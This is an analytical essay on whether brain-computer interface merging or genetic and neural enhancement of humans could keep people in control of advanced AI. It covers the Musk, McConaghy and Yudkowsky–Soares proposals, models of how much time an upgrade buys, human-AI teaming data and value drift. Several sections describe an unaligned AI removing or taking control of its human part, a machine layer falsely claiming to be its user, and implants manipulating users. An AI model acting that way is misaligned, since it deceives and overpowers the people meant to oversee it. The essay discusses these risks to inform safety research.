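niplav searched for an explanation of how a human would merge with an AI system and could not find a clear one. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, a philosophical survey of using AI to augment human thinking, likewise call the details of Musk's plan "much less clear" than the reasoning behind it. When people do describe something concrete, it is usually a quicker way to use a computer.

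Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July to join Conduit, a company that wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) predicts that AI systems will become a "natural, joyful extension of you". Bashkansky imagines putting on a headband at work one morning in 2027, looking at charts made by an AI agent and being confused by the labels. Conduit's software turns the confusion into a written request, and the agent relabels the charts. This would be delightful to use, but the agent would still be a separate system carrying out requests.

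niplav argues that a person at a keyboard could do everything that a person with a BCI could do to supervise an AI system, only more slowly. They could rate its behaviour, for instance, or study its inner workings. If no known kind of supervision makes a powerful system safe, speeding it up will not make it much safer.

Speed sometimes determines whether a person can control something. A driver who saw the road for only one second in every minute would crash, however good their judgement. Musk makes a similar point when he says that an AI system on a slow link would just go off by itself. But a faster link solves this problem only if the link is what slows the person down, and for conscious decisions the limit seems to be mostly in the brain.

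Advocates could answer that what matters is whether the AI becomes part of the user. McConaghy says people soon treat a bicycle or a keyboard as part of their own body. Urban, by contrast, briefly understood that the AI would be him, lost that understanding by the next day, and has drifted in and out of it since. But a feeling of ownership is a fact about the user's brain and does not show what the AI is trying to do. A bicycle has no goals that could differ from its rider's. McConaghy himself expects the machine part to insist that it is the user whether or not that is true, and grants that a hostile one might make that claim falsely to get in.

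### Whose goals would the pair pursue?

Musk hopes that a still cleverer AI layer might serve the cortex as the cortex serves the limbic system. The cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system, yet it spends a great deal of effort satisfying the limbic system's drives. niplav replies that the layers of the brain are a poor model for a powerful system that has different goals. The cortex and the limbic system also evolved together in one body and can't outlive it, whereas an AI system trained in a data centre could keep running without its human.

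If the AI has a goal that its human does not share, the human's ability to interfere is an obstacle. This is true for almost any such goal, so niplav concludes that an unaligned AI would have a reason to remove its human part or take control of it.

An implant that writes to the brain would make it easier to take control of its user. People have a lifetime of practice at spotting lies and flattery, but as far as niplav knows, nothing in the brain evolved to resist hostile signals sent straight to the neurons. An implant that only reads from the brain would avoid this danger, but an AI that understood its user well could still mislead them through a screen.

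A reply to the post *We have to Upgrade* argues that people can safely merge only with an AI that is already safe. They shouldn't give an AI they distrust access to their brains, and an AI that is trying to help will understand what they tell it in speech without needing that access.

McConaghy tries to escape the dilemma by starting small and making the AI trustworthy while it is still weak. That order is sensible, but good behaviour while the machine part is weak is limited evidence of how it will behave once it has outgrown its trainer and can outwit them. McConaghy acknowledges that at this stage the machine part might come to feel like a child, which takes guidance but is more or less on its own. He hopes that it would feel like the user instead, but offers no mechanism that would guarantee this.

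His plan is also a method of alignment, so its success depends on whether the training works. An implant might help with the training. niplav suggests people could use one to signal how much they liked the outcomes an AI proposed, or to follow the AI's reasoning in real time and catch it plotting. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued BCI research for alignment about one and a half times higher than before, but still thought other work was more promising, such as learning to interpret what happens inside AI systems.

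### The slower partner

When an AI system is worse than its user at most of a job, the AI limits what the pair can do. Once the AI is better, the human becomes the limit, because the AI has to wait for the human's decisions and translate its ideas into concepts a person can follow. A rival system with no human part doesn't have to do either.

Jim Rutt, the host of the show, raised this with McConaghy, comparing the merged AI to a tamed skateboard and its unmerged rivals to a Lamborghini. McConaghy agreed that the merged side might lose. His main hope was that humans would have more computing power and money to compete with, because they start out owning nearly everything. That advantage is real, but people have it without implants, and they lose some of it each time they give an AI system more to manage.

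A pair could keep up by letting the machine part decide more on its own. But the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued in 2005 that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the human part of a hybrid would hardly matter, leaving a mind almost indistinguishable from a pure AI. At the end of McConaghy's plan, the brain would supply about 0.1% of the pair's processing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who favours connecting brains to computers, wrote in 2001 that doing so would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

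The human part of a merged system could be small and still control it, just as a steering wheel directs a car without powering it. But a steering wheel works because the rest of the car is built to respond to it, and merging was supposed to get around the problem of making a powerful AI obey.

### How much time would an upgrade buy?

Kurzweil's estimate of a couple of decades may be too long. niplav observes that a BCI seems to offer people a one-off improvement. If it makes them twice as good at supervising AI, the benefit is gone once AI systems become twice as capable.

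Suppose that AI ability doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). Enhancement that makes people *m* times as able, once, keeps them level until AI has grown by the same factor. The time it buys is therefore

t = d · log₂ m

A fourfold gain takes AI two doublings to cancel. If each doubling takes six months, the gain buys twelve months.

| One-off gain | Time bought if AI doubles every 6 months | Time bought if AI doubles every 12 months |
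|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1,000 times | 5 years | 10 years |

Because the added time grows only with the logarithm of the improvement, even enormous improvements add modest amounts of time. If AI doubles every twelve months, adding two decades would require about a million-fold improvement.

These figures count from the moment AI catches up with unaided people, so an implant that arrives later would help less. In 2017 Musk told Urban that people without disabilities would be able to use one in eight to ten years. Neuralink now hopes for a first healthy user by 2030. Altman's company, Merge Labs, is thinking "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). McConaghy expected superintelligence between 2027 and 2034. If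 AI passed people two years before implants went on sale, and doubled in capability every six months, it would be 16 times as capable as unaided people by the time anyone could buy one. It would still be four times as capable as people whose implants had quadrupled their abilities.

The outlook improves if enhancement compounds too, for instance because enhanced engineers design better implants. Say that after the initial gain people's ability doubles every *h* months, more slowly than AI's. The time bought becomes

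t = log₂ m · dh/(h − d)

If AI's ability doubles every six months, a one-time fourfold gain would let people keep up with it for 12 months. If their ability also doubled every 24 months after that gain, they would keep up for 16 months. Doubling every 12 months would extend this to 24 months, and doubling every seven months would extend it to seven years. If they matched AI's six-month rate, they would never fall behind. Continued improvement therefore helps a great deal only when it is nearly as fast as AI's.

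It is hard to imagine brain implants improving at that pace when they require surgery and clinical trials. A patient's two years in Neuralink's pivotal trial would be long enough for four doublings of AI. Software updates are faster, but so far they have mostly improved how implants decode brain signals. The machine part of a merged human and AI could grow as fast as rival AI systems, since it would run on similar chips, but then all the growth would be in the part that de Garis expected to take over.

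The reasoning above treats ability as a single quantity, which it isn't, and assumes that overseeing an AI twice as capable takes a person twice as capable. Overseers might need less ability than that, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, or more if the AI was trying to deceive them. When Urban asked whether an implant would close the gap in thinking speed, Musk conceded that an implant would not solve everything but called it "directionally correct". Twelve extra months would help a lot if the world was about to solve alignment by other means, but very little if it was no closer by the end of them.

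### Could the person still agree to what the pair does?

Kenta Kitamura's *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) presents a mathematical model of what happens to the human part as AI improves. The model assumes that the user's own brain must do any processing that directly determines whether their consent is valid.

A person's capacity for consent is some function g(Φ_H, I_flow) that rises with both the brain's processing capacity, Φ_H, and the information the brain must exchange with the machine to reach a decision, I_flow. The brain cannot handle a flow greater than its own capacity, so I_flow is at most Φ_H, and the capacity for consent is at most g(Φ_H, Φ_H). This limit does not depend on how powerful the machine is. If the brain's capacity were 1 and g added its two inputs, the limit would be 2, whether the machine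 was ten times as powerful as the brain or ten million times.

Kitamura then assumes that AI ability grows exponentially. People need no enhancement until AI equals the natural brain, and after that an implant is enough until AI reaches the consent limit. If that limit is twice the natural brain's ability and AI ability doubles every six months, an implant would be enough for only six months. Kitamura concludes that people could then compete only by adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The new tissue counts as brain, so it raises the limit. But it might also disturb the user's sense of who they are, and larger organoids might disturb it more, so Kitamura prefers to combine a small organoid with an implant.

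Nearly all of the model's conclusions follow from its starting assumption. Musk claims that the machine layer would be you. If he is right, its processing is yours and the limit disappears. Kitamura rules this out for silicon and allows it for added tissue, but gives no reason why a decision made in a laboratory-grown organoid would be more truly yours than one made in silicon. The model also assumes that engineers could enlarge organoids indefinitely, and it leaves out how fast any of these technologies might improve.

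People also probably do not need to match a machine's abilities to consent to its work. Patients consent to operations that they could not perform or even follow, because they can judge the purpose, the risks and the surgeon. A person might authorise a machine's work in the same way if they had reason to trust the machine.

In the model, the pair's total processing has no ceiling. The pair could keep competing past the consent limit, but the person would understand a shrinking share of what it did on their behalf. Even if this counts as survival, the person would no longer be in control.

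### What happens when people and AI work together now

Nobody has tested a person merged with an AI, but people have worked with AI systems through screens for years, and researchers have measured the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for cases where a person with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" for those where the two together do better than either alone. To compete with unmerged AI, a merged pair would need synergy, or at least would have to do no worse than its AI would alone.

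Chess is a hopeful precedent for humans joining with AI. Rutt told McConaghy that for about 18 years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, human experts working with computers could beat any computer playing alone. That period is over, and Rutt suspected that a similar period for general AI might last less than two years.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two was stronger alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the results depended on which partner was stronger. Teams beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one judgement task from the 2024 analysis in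 which people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%.

Newer systems have not changed the pattern. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data from 420 papers. Human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35. The equivalent loss in 2024 was 0.23, but the new estimate is too uncertain to show that the loss has grown. Results also varied widely between experiments. Because the analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, many of the AI systems in it are probably weaker than today's.

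Individual trials show how much worse people using AI can do than AI alone. In a diagnosis experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, doctors scored a median of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a tournament to predict which new businesses would do well, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that averaging in a human expert's forecasts never improved on the best model. The tournament combined forecasts only after they were made, so it didn't test whether people and models would do better if the people discussed the forecasts with the models.

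Some human-AI teams do perform better than either the person or the AI alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which such teams judged the quality of medical and scientific evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) found gains of 2.1% to 5.8% on image-labelling tasks. The largest gains came from pairs whose members differed most in how well their confidence matched their accuracy, which makes it easier to tell whose answer to use. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, found that teams did better when people learned how their decisions had turned out and the AI explained its advice.

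*AutoAnalysis* found better results when the human and the AI divided a job between them. The finding is exploratory, but it is a problem for advocates of merging, because these partners did well by staying separate.

The 2024 analysis suggests that human-AI teams fail because people are bad at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, not because they exchange information too slowly. An implant of the kind Musk describes would speed up the exchange but might make that judgment worse. A doctor who reads a suggestion on a screen can ask where it came from and whether to believe it. If the same suggestion felt like the doctor's own idea, the doctor would have no obvious moment to question it.

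These experiments measure how well teams perform, not how safe they are. A person who slows an AI system down might still be worth having if they occasionally stop it from doing something terrible. But a company or an army in a hurry will be tempted to remove that person to avoid the delay.

### What would have to be true

Merging with AI would protect people only if the machine part pursued its user's goals, and kept doing so after it became much more intelligent than the user. The user would also need a way to overrule the machine part that the machine part could not disable or persuade them not to use. Laws, technical limits or other AI systems working for humans would also have to stop AI systems without a human part from defeating the merged humans.

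Musk's answer to the last problem is that if billions of people each had an AI layer, no single person or machine could easily dominate the rest. But this would work only if the layers failed independently. If most of them came from a few companies and shared a flaw, a billion merged people might go wrong at the same time. Rutt worried that the machine parts would be in constant contact and might together become something that no user had chosen.

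A world that met all these conditions would have aligned its AI systems and brought the dangerous ones under control. People might still want to merge with AI for pleasure, curiosity or productivity, but most of their protection would have come from that alignment and control. BCIs could conceivably help the world get there without anyone merging. The reply to *We have to Upgrade* describes a scenario in which American and Chinese leaders use them to prove to each other that they are telling the truth about an AI treaty, which would require a very good lie detector.

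## Could enhanced humans make AI safe before it outruns them?

Enhancement might help even if nobody merges with a machine. If alignment is too hard for today's researchers, smarter ones might solve it. They would not need to stay ahead of AI afterwards, because AI systems built on their solution would be safe.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that smarter humans could help solve AI alignment. They think that alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely seems right. Most sciences survive such mistakes because experiments expose them, but a mistake in aligning a superintelligence could kill everyone before anybody corrected it. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and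 Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond him would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect an idea to work only when it did.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI systems solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system clever enough to solve it would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They say humans come "pre-aligned" because even the smartest share everyone else's basic social motives. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that smarter people might negotiate better treaties and design better policies, which would help even if they couldn't solve alignment.

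Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on amplifying human intelligence, sets a more exact target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*: many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. That is about one person in a trillion, or an IQ of 205 if the scale still means anything there. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so probably none of them reached that level. Yudkowsky and Soares call their own proposal modest, but it would take people a step or two beyond Einstein, which would also be radical enhancement.

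### Choosing among embryos

Some fertility clinics already offer a weak form of genetic enhancement. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. They can then read each embryo's DNA from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score. Nobody alters its DNA, so the couple could have had the same child without the screening.

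The expected gain in IQ over an embryo picked at random is

gain = kₙ × s

Here s is the standard deviation, in IQ points, of the differences between a couple's embryos that the score can predict. kₙ is how many standard deviations above the average embryo the best of n is expected to be. It grows slowly with n because each added embryo is less likely to be the best so far. The second has an even chance of beating the first, but the hundredth has only a one in a hundred chance of beating all the others, and would usually do so by a small margin.

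Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, simulated ten million couples and set s at 7.5 points, which corresponds to a score that explains half of the variation in IQ. No existing score comes close to explaining that much. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, assumed a score that explains a third, which limits the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 9 points.

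The best published scores are still well below that. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports one that explains 16.4% of the variation in a reasoning test. Part of a score's accuracy may come from family circumstances that are correlated with certain genes, which doesn't help in choosing between siblings. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) therefore compared brothers and sisters, including 4,642 pairs from the UK Biobank health study. After correcting for the unreliability of short tests, it found a within-family association of about 0.45, according to the abstract quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution. So if two siblings' scores are one standard deviation apart, their abilities should differ by about 0.45 standard deviations, or nearly 7 IQ points. The standard deviation of scores between siblings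 is about 0.71 times that of the whole population, so s is roughly 15 × 0.45 × 0.71, or 4.8 points.

| Embryos to choose from | kₙ | Gain with Shulman and Bostrom's s of 7.5 | Gain with the newer s of 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 12.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 15.6 points |

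Most couples would gain less than the table suggests. They may have only a few embryos, and the best one may not lead to a birth. The newer score keeps only 66% of its effect in African Americans. A couple's embryos also cluster around the parents' average score, so the best of ten from average parents is a somewhat above-average child. *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* shows this clustering with a score for diabetes risk. Choosing for one trait can also shift another that shares some of the same genes, as *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* discusses.

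A gain of seven IQ points could still matter to a society. If every child were the best of ten embryos, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would roughly quadruple, because a small shift in the average has a large effect on the extremes. But selecting embryos this way would not produce anyone like the people Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

Repeated selection could go much further. In *iterated embryo selection*, which Shulman first described in 2009, a laboratory would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and select again. Several generations would pass in less time than one child takes to grow up, and the theoretical gain is several standard deviations. The main obstacle is turning stem cells into eggs and sperm.

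### Engineering a genome

Benson-Tilsen favours building the genome directly. Scientists would edit a stem cell, or assemble one from the best available chromosomes, until it contained many variants associated with high IQ, and then produce a baby from it. If the finished genome's genetic score for IQ were ten standard deviations above average, the expected gain in IQ would be ten standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between the score and IQ. Benson-Tilsen uses a score that explains at least 12% of the variation in IQ, which means a correlation of just over a third. The gain is then more than 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. The newer score, which explains 16.4%, would give about 60.

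This would take the child of average parents to 150 or 160, far short of 205. Reaching 205 would require exceptional parents or much better scores. The calculation also assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up in a genome unlike any that has existed. A comment on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* extends the same logic to a predicted IQ of around 1,700, which is a good reason to distrust the method's predictions even well below that.

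The biggest technical gap is in knowing how to set the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. A normal embryo gets the right marks from its egg and sperm, but nobody fully understands how to give them to an engineered cell. A mistake could harm the child.

Estimates of how long human intelligence amplification (HIA) would take vary widely. In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), one person thinks $200 million to $1 billion could make the technology work within five or ten years. Another guesses about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation should reach adulthood in good health before anyone attempts larger changes. The longer estimate seems closer to what a responsible regulator would require.

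Editing adults' brain cells would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, the editing tools damage some DNA, and getting them into enough cells is hard.

### Implants, grafts and emulated brains

Benson-Tilsen has little hope for linking brains to computers, because nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help neurons think. Linking brain tissue to other brain tissue looks more promising. About half of the human brain is wiring that carries signals between regions, which is slow compared with metal or optical fibre. Millions of electrodes in different regions, joined by faster artificial wiring, might let those regions work together better. Today's implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major improvement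 would need more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which may be acceptable for a paralysed patient with a thousand electrodes but not for a healthy person with a million.

Linking two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections. But they would still be two separate people who exchange signals quickly, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that they would be much better at hard philosophical problems.

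In *We have to Upgrade* (2023), Jed McCaleb estimated that humans were about 15 years from upgrading their minds, probably through BCIs, and about six years from losing control of AI. One reader replied that the chance of an upgrade within 15 years was essentially zero, and that it would be 30 years away even with radical breakthroughs.

Surgeons could also transplant at least 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into a patient's brain. Researchers have tried smaller transplants as a treatment for brain damage, and there is some evidence that laboratory-grown human brain tissue can integrate into the brains of mice. But 100 million neurons is only about 0.1% of the number a person already has, so the benefit would depend heavily on where they went and what they connected to. If long-distance wiring is what limits human thought, extra neurons might add very little. Nobody can yet grow neurons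 of high enough quality for this, so any estimate of when it will be possible is a guess.

Whole-brain emulation is the most ambitious route. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, where they could run the simulated mind faster, copy it and experiment with improvements. *Biological superintelligence* presents it as a way to avoid the alignment problem altogether, if it arrives before human-level AI. Benson-Tilsen considers it the riskiest of these methods. Thinking depends on processes inside neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and neuroscientists know little about them. Programmers would have to fill the gaps by trial and error, which could produce a mind with distorted values. A partly successful emulation might also teach AI developers how to build something dangerous. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview cites a 48% chance of emulation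 by 2039 from the prediction market Manifold. Another points out that traders there have strong reasons to prefer questions that resolve soon.

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists ranked ways brain technology might help with alignment. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, they expected the approaches they thought would help most to take the longest and be the least feasible.

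### Children born in 2027

An embryo transferred this month would be born in 2027 and turn 18 in 2045. A critic commenting on *new cause area human intelligence amplification* notes that an enhanced child would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher.

Many AI forecasters expect the decisive events much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, their November forecast for the AI Futures Project, they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They relied most on a report in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because its AI was helping.

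Others read the evidence differently. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, and OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks AI can complete in tests and in real work. At an 80% success rate, AI systems could handle jobs of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates extrapolated from the tests were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

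The AI Futures Project has also changed its mind repeatedly. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the project's December 2025 model gave July 2034 as a representative date for superintelligence. By the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster had moved the date for AI that could replace human programmers more than a year earlier. The exact dates are too uncertain to plan around, but even if the slower forecast of July 2034 is right, a child born from today's embryo would be six when superintelligence arrived.

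| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| AI can replace the best human AI researchers, in Lifland and colleagues | Probably 2027 |
| Superintelligence, in the same group's December 2025 model | 2034 |
| Upgraded humans, in *We have to Upgrade* | About 2038 |
| Whole-brain emulation, in the Manifold market | 48% chance by 2039 |
| A child from an embryo chosen today turns 18 | 2045 |
| That child starts research at 20 to 25 | 2047 to 2052 |
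| A child with an engineered genome starts research, if the technology takes 5 to 10 years | 2052 to 2062 |

Embryo selection could help in time only if the sceptics are right by about two decades. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a substantial chance that human-level AI will not arrive for many decades, and values enhancement research for those futures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that dangerous AI arrives between 40 and 50 years from now. Research that produced enhanced scientists in 40 years instead of 50 would then supply them before dangerous AI arrives in an additional 5% of futures. That could easily justify the cost of the research, but people would not usually call a precaution that helps one time in 20 a necessary adaptation.

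### Why the plan comes with a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human enhancement is too slow to be a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and they write that it cannot work alongside AI development. Even researchers far more capable than Einstein might need years or decades to solve alignment, and they could not do it while racing companies that build AI without solving it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. They invite people who dislike human enhancement to support the shutdown anyway and argue about enhancement later.

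This plan requires the halt, and enhancement is one way to use the time. The halt would need to be very long. If the plan relied on enhancing embryos, the halt would have to last at least 20 years before the first enhanced researchers started work, and then continue until they finished. A former neuroscience student who replied to *We have to Upgrade* once hoped that substantial enhancement was 15 to 30 years away, but later revised that to 50 to 75 and moved into AI safety. That person now thinks effort is better spent lengthening the delay than speeding up enhancement.

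A long halt would give researchers of ordinary ability the same decades to work on alignment. Whether they would succeed depends on how hard it is, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is far beyond them. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but says the case for putting its likelihood above 98% is much weaker than Yudkowsky claims. If alignment is merely difficult, several thousand capable people with 20 years and better tools might well solve it. The critic who raised the 20 to 25 years would instead make AI safe first, then use it to develop enhancement.

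### Would safety researchers gain more than AI developers?

People who could solve alignment could probably also build more powerful AI. Benson-Tilsen, who favours enhancement, has set out the arguments on both sides.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) makes the optimistic case that greater human intelligence should help AI safety more than AI development. Good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, just as surgery takes more knowledge than wounding someone with a knife. Safety also relies more on theory, because AI developers can learn from failed experiments, while the people aligning the first superintelligence may get only one attempt. Greater intelligence might also help developers see the danger. If nearly all the smartest people in the field said that superintelligence would be deadly, the others would find it harder to tell themselves that the critics didn't understand the technology.

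Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AI, since millions of geniuses could cure diseases without it. This seems optimistic because companies also build AI expecting it to be cheaper than people, and a larger supply of geniuses would not make hiring one cheaper than using software.

Benson-Tilsen also applies the reversal test, a check for bias towards the status quo. If making people smarter would increase the danger, would making them less smart reduce it? Benson-Tilsen says no, and finds it implausible that humanity already has exactly the safest level of intelligence. But "yes" is a reasonable answer, because a less intelligent humanity would take longer to build superintelligence, perhaps long enough for its institutions to prepare. Benson-Tilsen also allows that the status quo might be best because laws and customs have adapted to people as they are,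 and a sudden change could happen too fast for them to adjust.

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* makes the pessimistic case that alignment gains mainly from a few extraordinary people, while AI development also gains from many moderately clever ones. AI developers can run experiments, see quickly what works and combine one another's ideas, so a large number of fairly clever people can contribute at once. Alignment research often advances by discovering why an approach cannot work. Researchers have to understand many such results before they can make progress, so the work is harder to divide. It also depends more on patience and a willingness to find fault with one's own ideas, which IQ tests don't measure well. If that is right, the seven or so IQ points available from embryo selection would help AI development more than alignment.

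Speeding up both groups equally would not be enough either. Suppose developers need ten more years to build superintelligence and alignment researchers need 40 to make it safe. If enhancement doubled the speed of both groups, developers would need five years and alignment researchers 20. Alignment would still come too late, and the disaster would happen five years sooner. To finish first, alignment researchers would need a speedup more than four times as large as the developers'.

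A halt to AI development would give enhanced humans more time to make AI safe, but enhancement could also make the halt harder to enforce. Governments can find large data centres by their chips and electricity use, but they would struggle to detect theorists looking for new AI methods on ordinary computers. Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to be especially helpful for this theoretical work, because it is limited mainly by ideas. During a halt of several decades, a growing population of enhanced people might find a way to build dangerous AI without a large data centre.

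Enhanced humans might not choose to work on AI safety, since high intelligence has not been enough to make most people do so. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimates that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and observes that almost none of them work on reducing the danger from AI. Other commenters think fewer people have IQs that high. However, most of these people are not building AI either, and people with far higher intelligence might behave differently.

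Wiser people might choose safer projects, so some advocates want to enhance more than intelligence. The critic in the *new cause area* discussion suggests offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept moral enhancement. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that wisdom has no established test comparable to the IQ test. Scientists build polygenic scores by comparing people's genes with measurements of a trait, so they would need a good way to measure wisdom before they could build a good score for it.

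The outcome also depends on who is enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a team of visibly altruistic people, enhanced slowly and working in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use the technology, because restricting it would be unfair and probably impossible. An institution that enhanced adults could at least choose people who already worked on safety. This isn't possible with embryo selection or genome engineering, and a child enhanced in the hope that they would work on alignment might grow up to prefer a better-paid job at an AI company.

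## Would a much more capable person still want what humans want?

Any plan that relies on enhanced people assumes that they will still care about others after the enhancement. An enhanced researcher who left alignment for a better-paid job would be a disappointment, but one who stopped caring what happened to other people would be a threat, and a worse one than an ordinary callous person because they could do much more.

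### The case for trusting an enhanced human

Developers cannot be certain which goals an AI system has picked up, but an enhanced adult already had goals before the enhancement. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) writes that people throughout history have valued the survival and security of their societies, loved their relatives, especially their children, and felt some empathy for outsiders. Blackford doubts that the list of universal human values is much longer, but even these values are more than anyone can assume an AI system has.

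An enhanced adult also has a body that feels pain and needs food and air, which gives them a stake in keeping the world fit for humans. Their friends and family have known them for years and might notice if they became less caring. An AI system need not have any of this. If it talks as though it did, that may only be because it learnt from human writing.

Enhanced people's human bodies, families and values are a real advantage, but they do not guarantee good conduct, since slave traders had them too. The argument is also weaker for people enhanced before birth, because they have no earlier, unenhanced self to compare them with.

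How far an enhanced person keeps human values may depend on what engineers add to the brain. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for coping with human-level AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) suggest that people might remain roughly human-like and keep their original values if the extension works the way the brain does and joins it gradually. They add that connecting the brain to very different programs could change how the brain itself works, and that even smaller differences could lead people to adopt "cyborg values" distinct from ordinary human ones.

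### When the added part does more of the thinking

Value drift is a change in what an agent wants that its earlier self would not have endorsed. It could happen without a malfunction or a hostile AI. Suppose an implant suggests how its user should spend money and time, and learns from which suggestions the user accepts. As the user gets used to the implant, suggestions that once seemed a little cold start to seem sensible, and the implant then learns from these new reactions. The user approves of what the implant is doing at every stage, but by standards that the implant has helped to change.

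Small changes in what a person cares about can add up. If each upgrade replaced 2% of a person's concerns, and no later upgrade restored any of them, 50 upgrades would leave 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of the original concerns, and the person would never have noticed a change of more than 2%. Real changes might partly cancel out, and some would be improvements. If someone became less selfish after understanding other people better, their earlier self might well have welcomed the change. But the earlier self can judge a change only if it can follow the reasons for it, and radical enhancement might produce reasons that no unenhanced person could follow.

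Competition could make drift more likely. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Bostrom has speculated that people might hand many of their skills to external modules that are not conscious, and eventually stop experiencing anything. Modules that altered their users' values could be so advantageous that those users would outcompete emulated minds that refused the modules. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly thought that minds could stay competitive with AI only by becoming very different from human minds. If they are right, enhanced people who kept their human values would tend to lose to those who didn't, which is a problem for anyone who wants enhancement in order to keep up with AI.

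### Agar's argument that the person would lose what they value

Agar argues against radical enhancement mainly because of what it would do to the enhanced person. According to Blackford, the argument relies heavily on what Agar calls transformative change, which alters someone's mind or body so much that they have good reason to evaluate their experiences, beliefs or achievements differently. For example, after a large enough enhancement, a violinist who loves playing in an amateur quartet might find it as dull as a clapping game.

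Agar holds that members of one species can properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. He therefore thinks people should judge an enhancement by human standards rather than by how much it raises their abilities. By those standards, people could lose more than they gain from a radical enhancement. Agar worries, for example, that people who lived for many centuries might lose their attachment to the causes and people they love now. They might be glad of the change afterwards, but because they would be judging it by their new values, this would not show that it was a good choice by their old ones.

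Blackford replies that people's values vary a great deal, and that even the shared ones need not include staying human and may include frustration with human limits. People also often choose things they expect to change their priorities, such as having a child or training as a doctor, because they value some openness to change in their own values. Blackford grants that radical enhancement is importantly different because nobody has yet undergone it, whereas a would-be doctor can watch other doctors. He therefore recommends reaching it through moderate enhancements, with pauses to assess the results.

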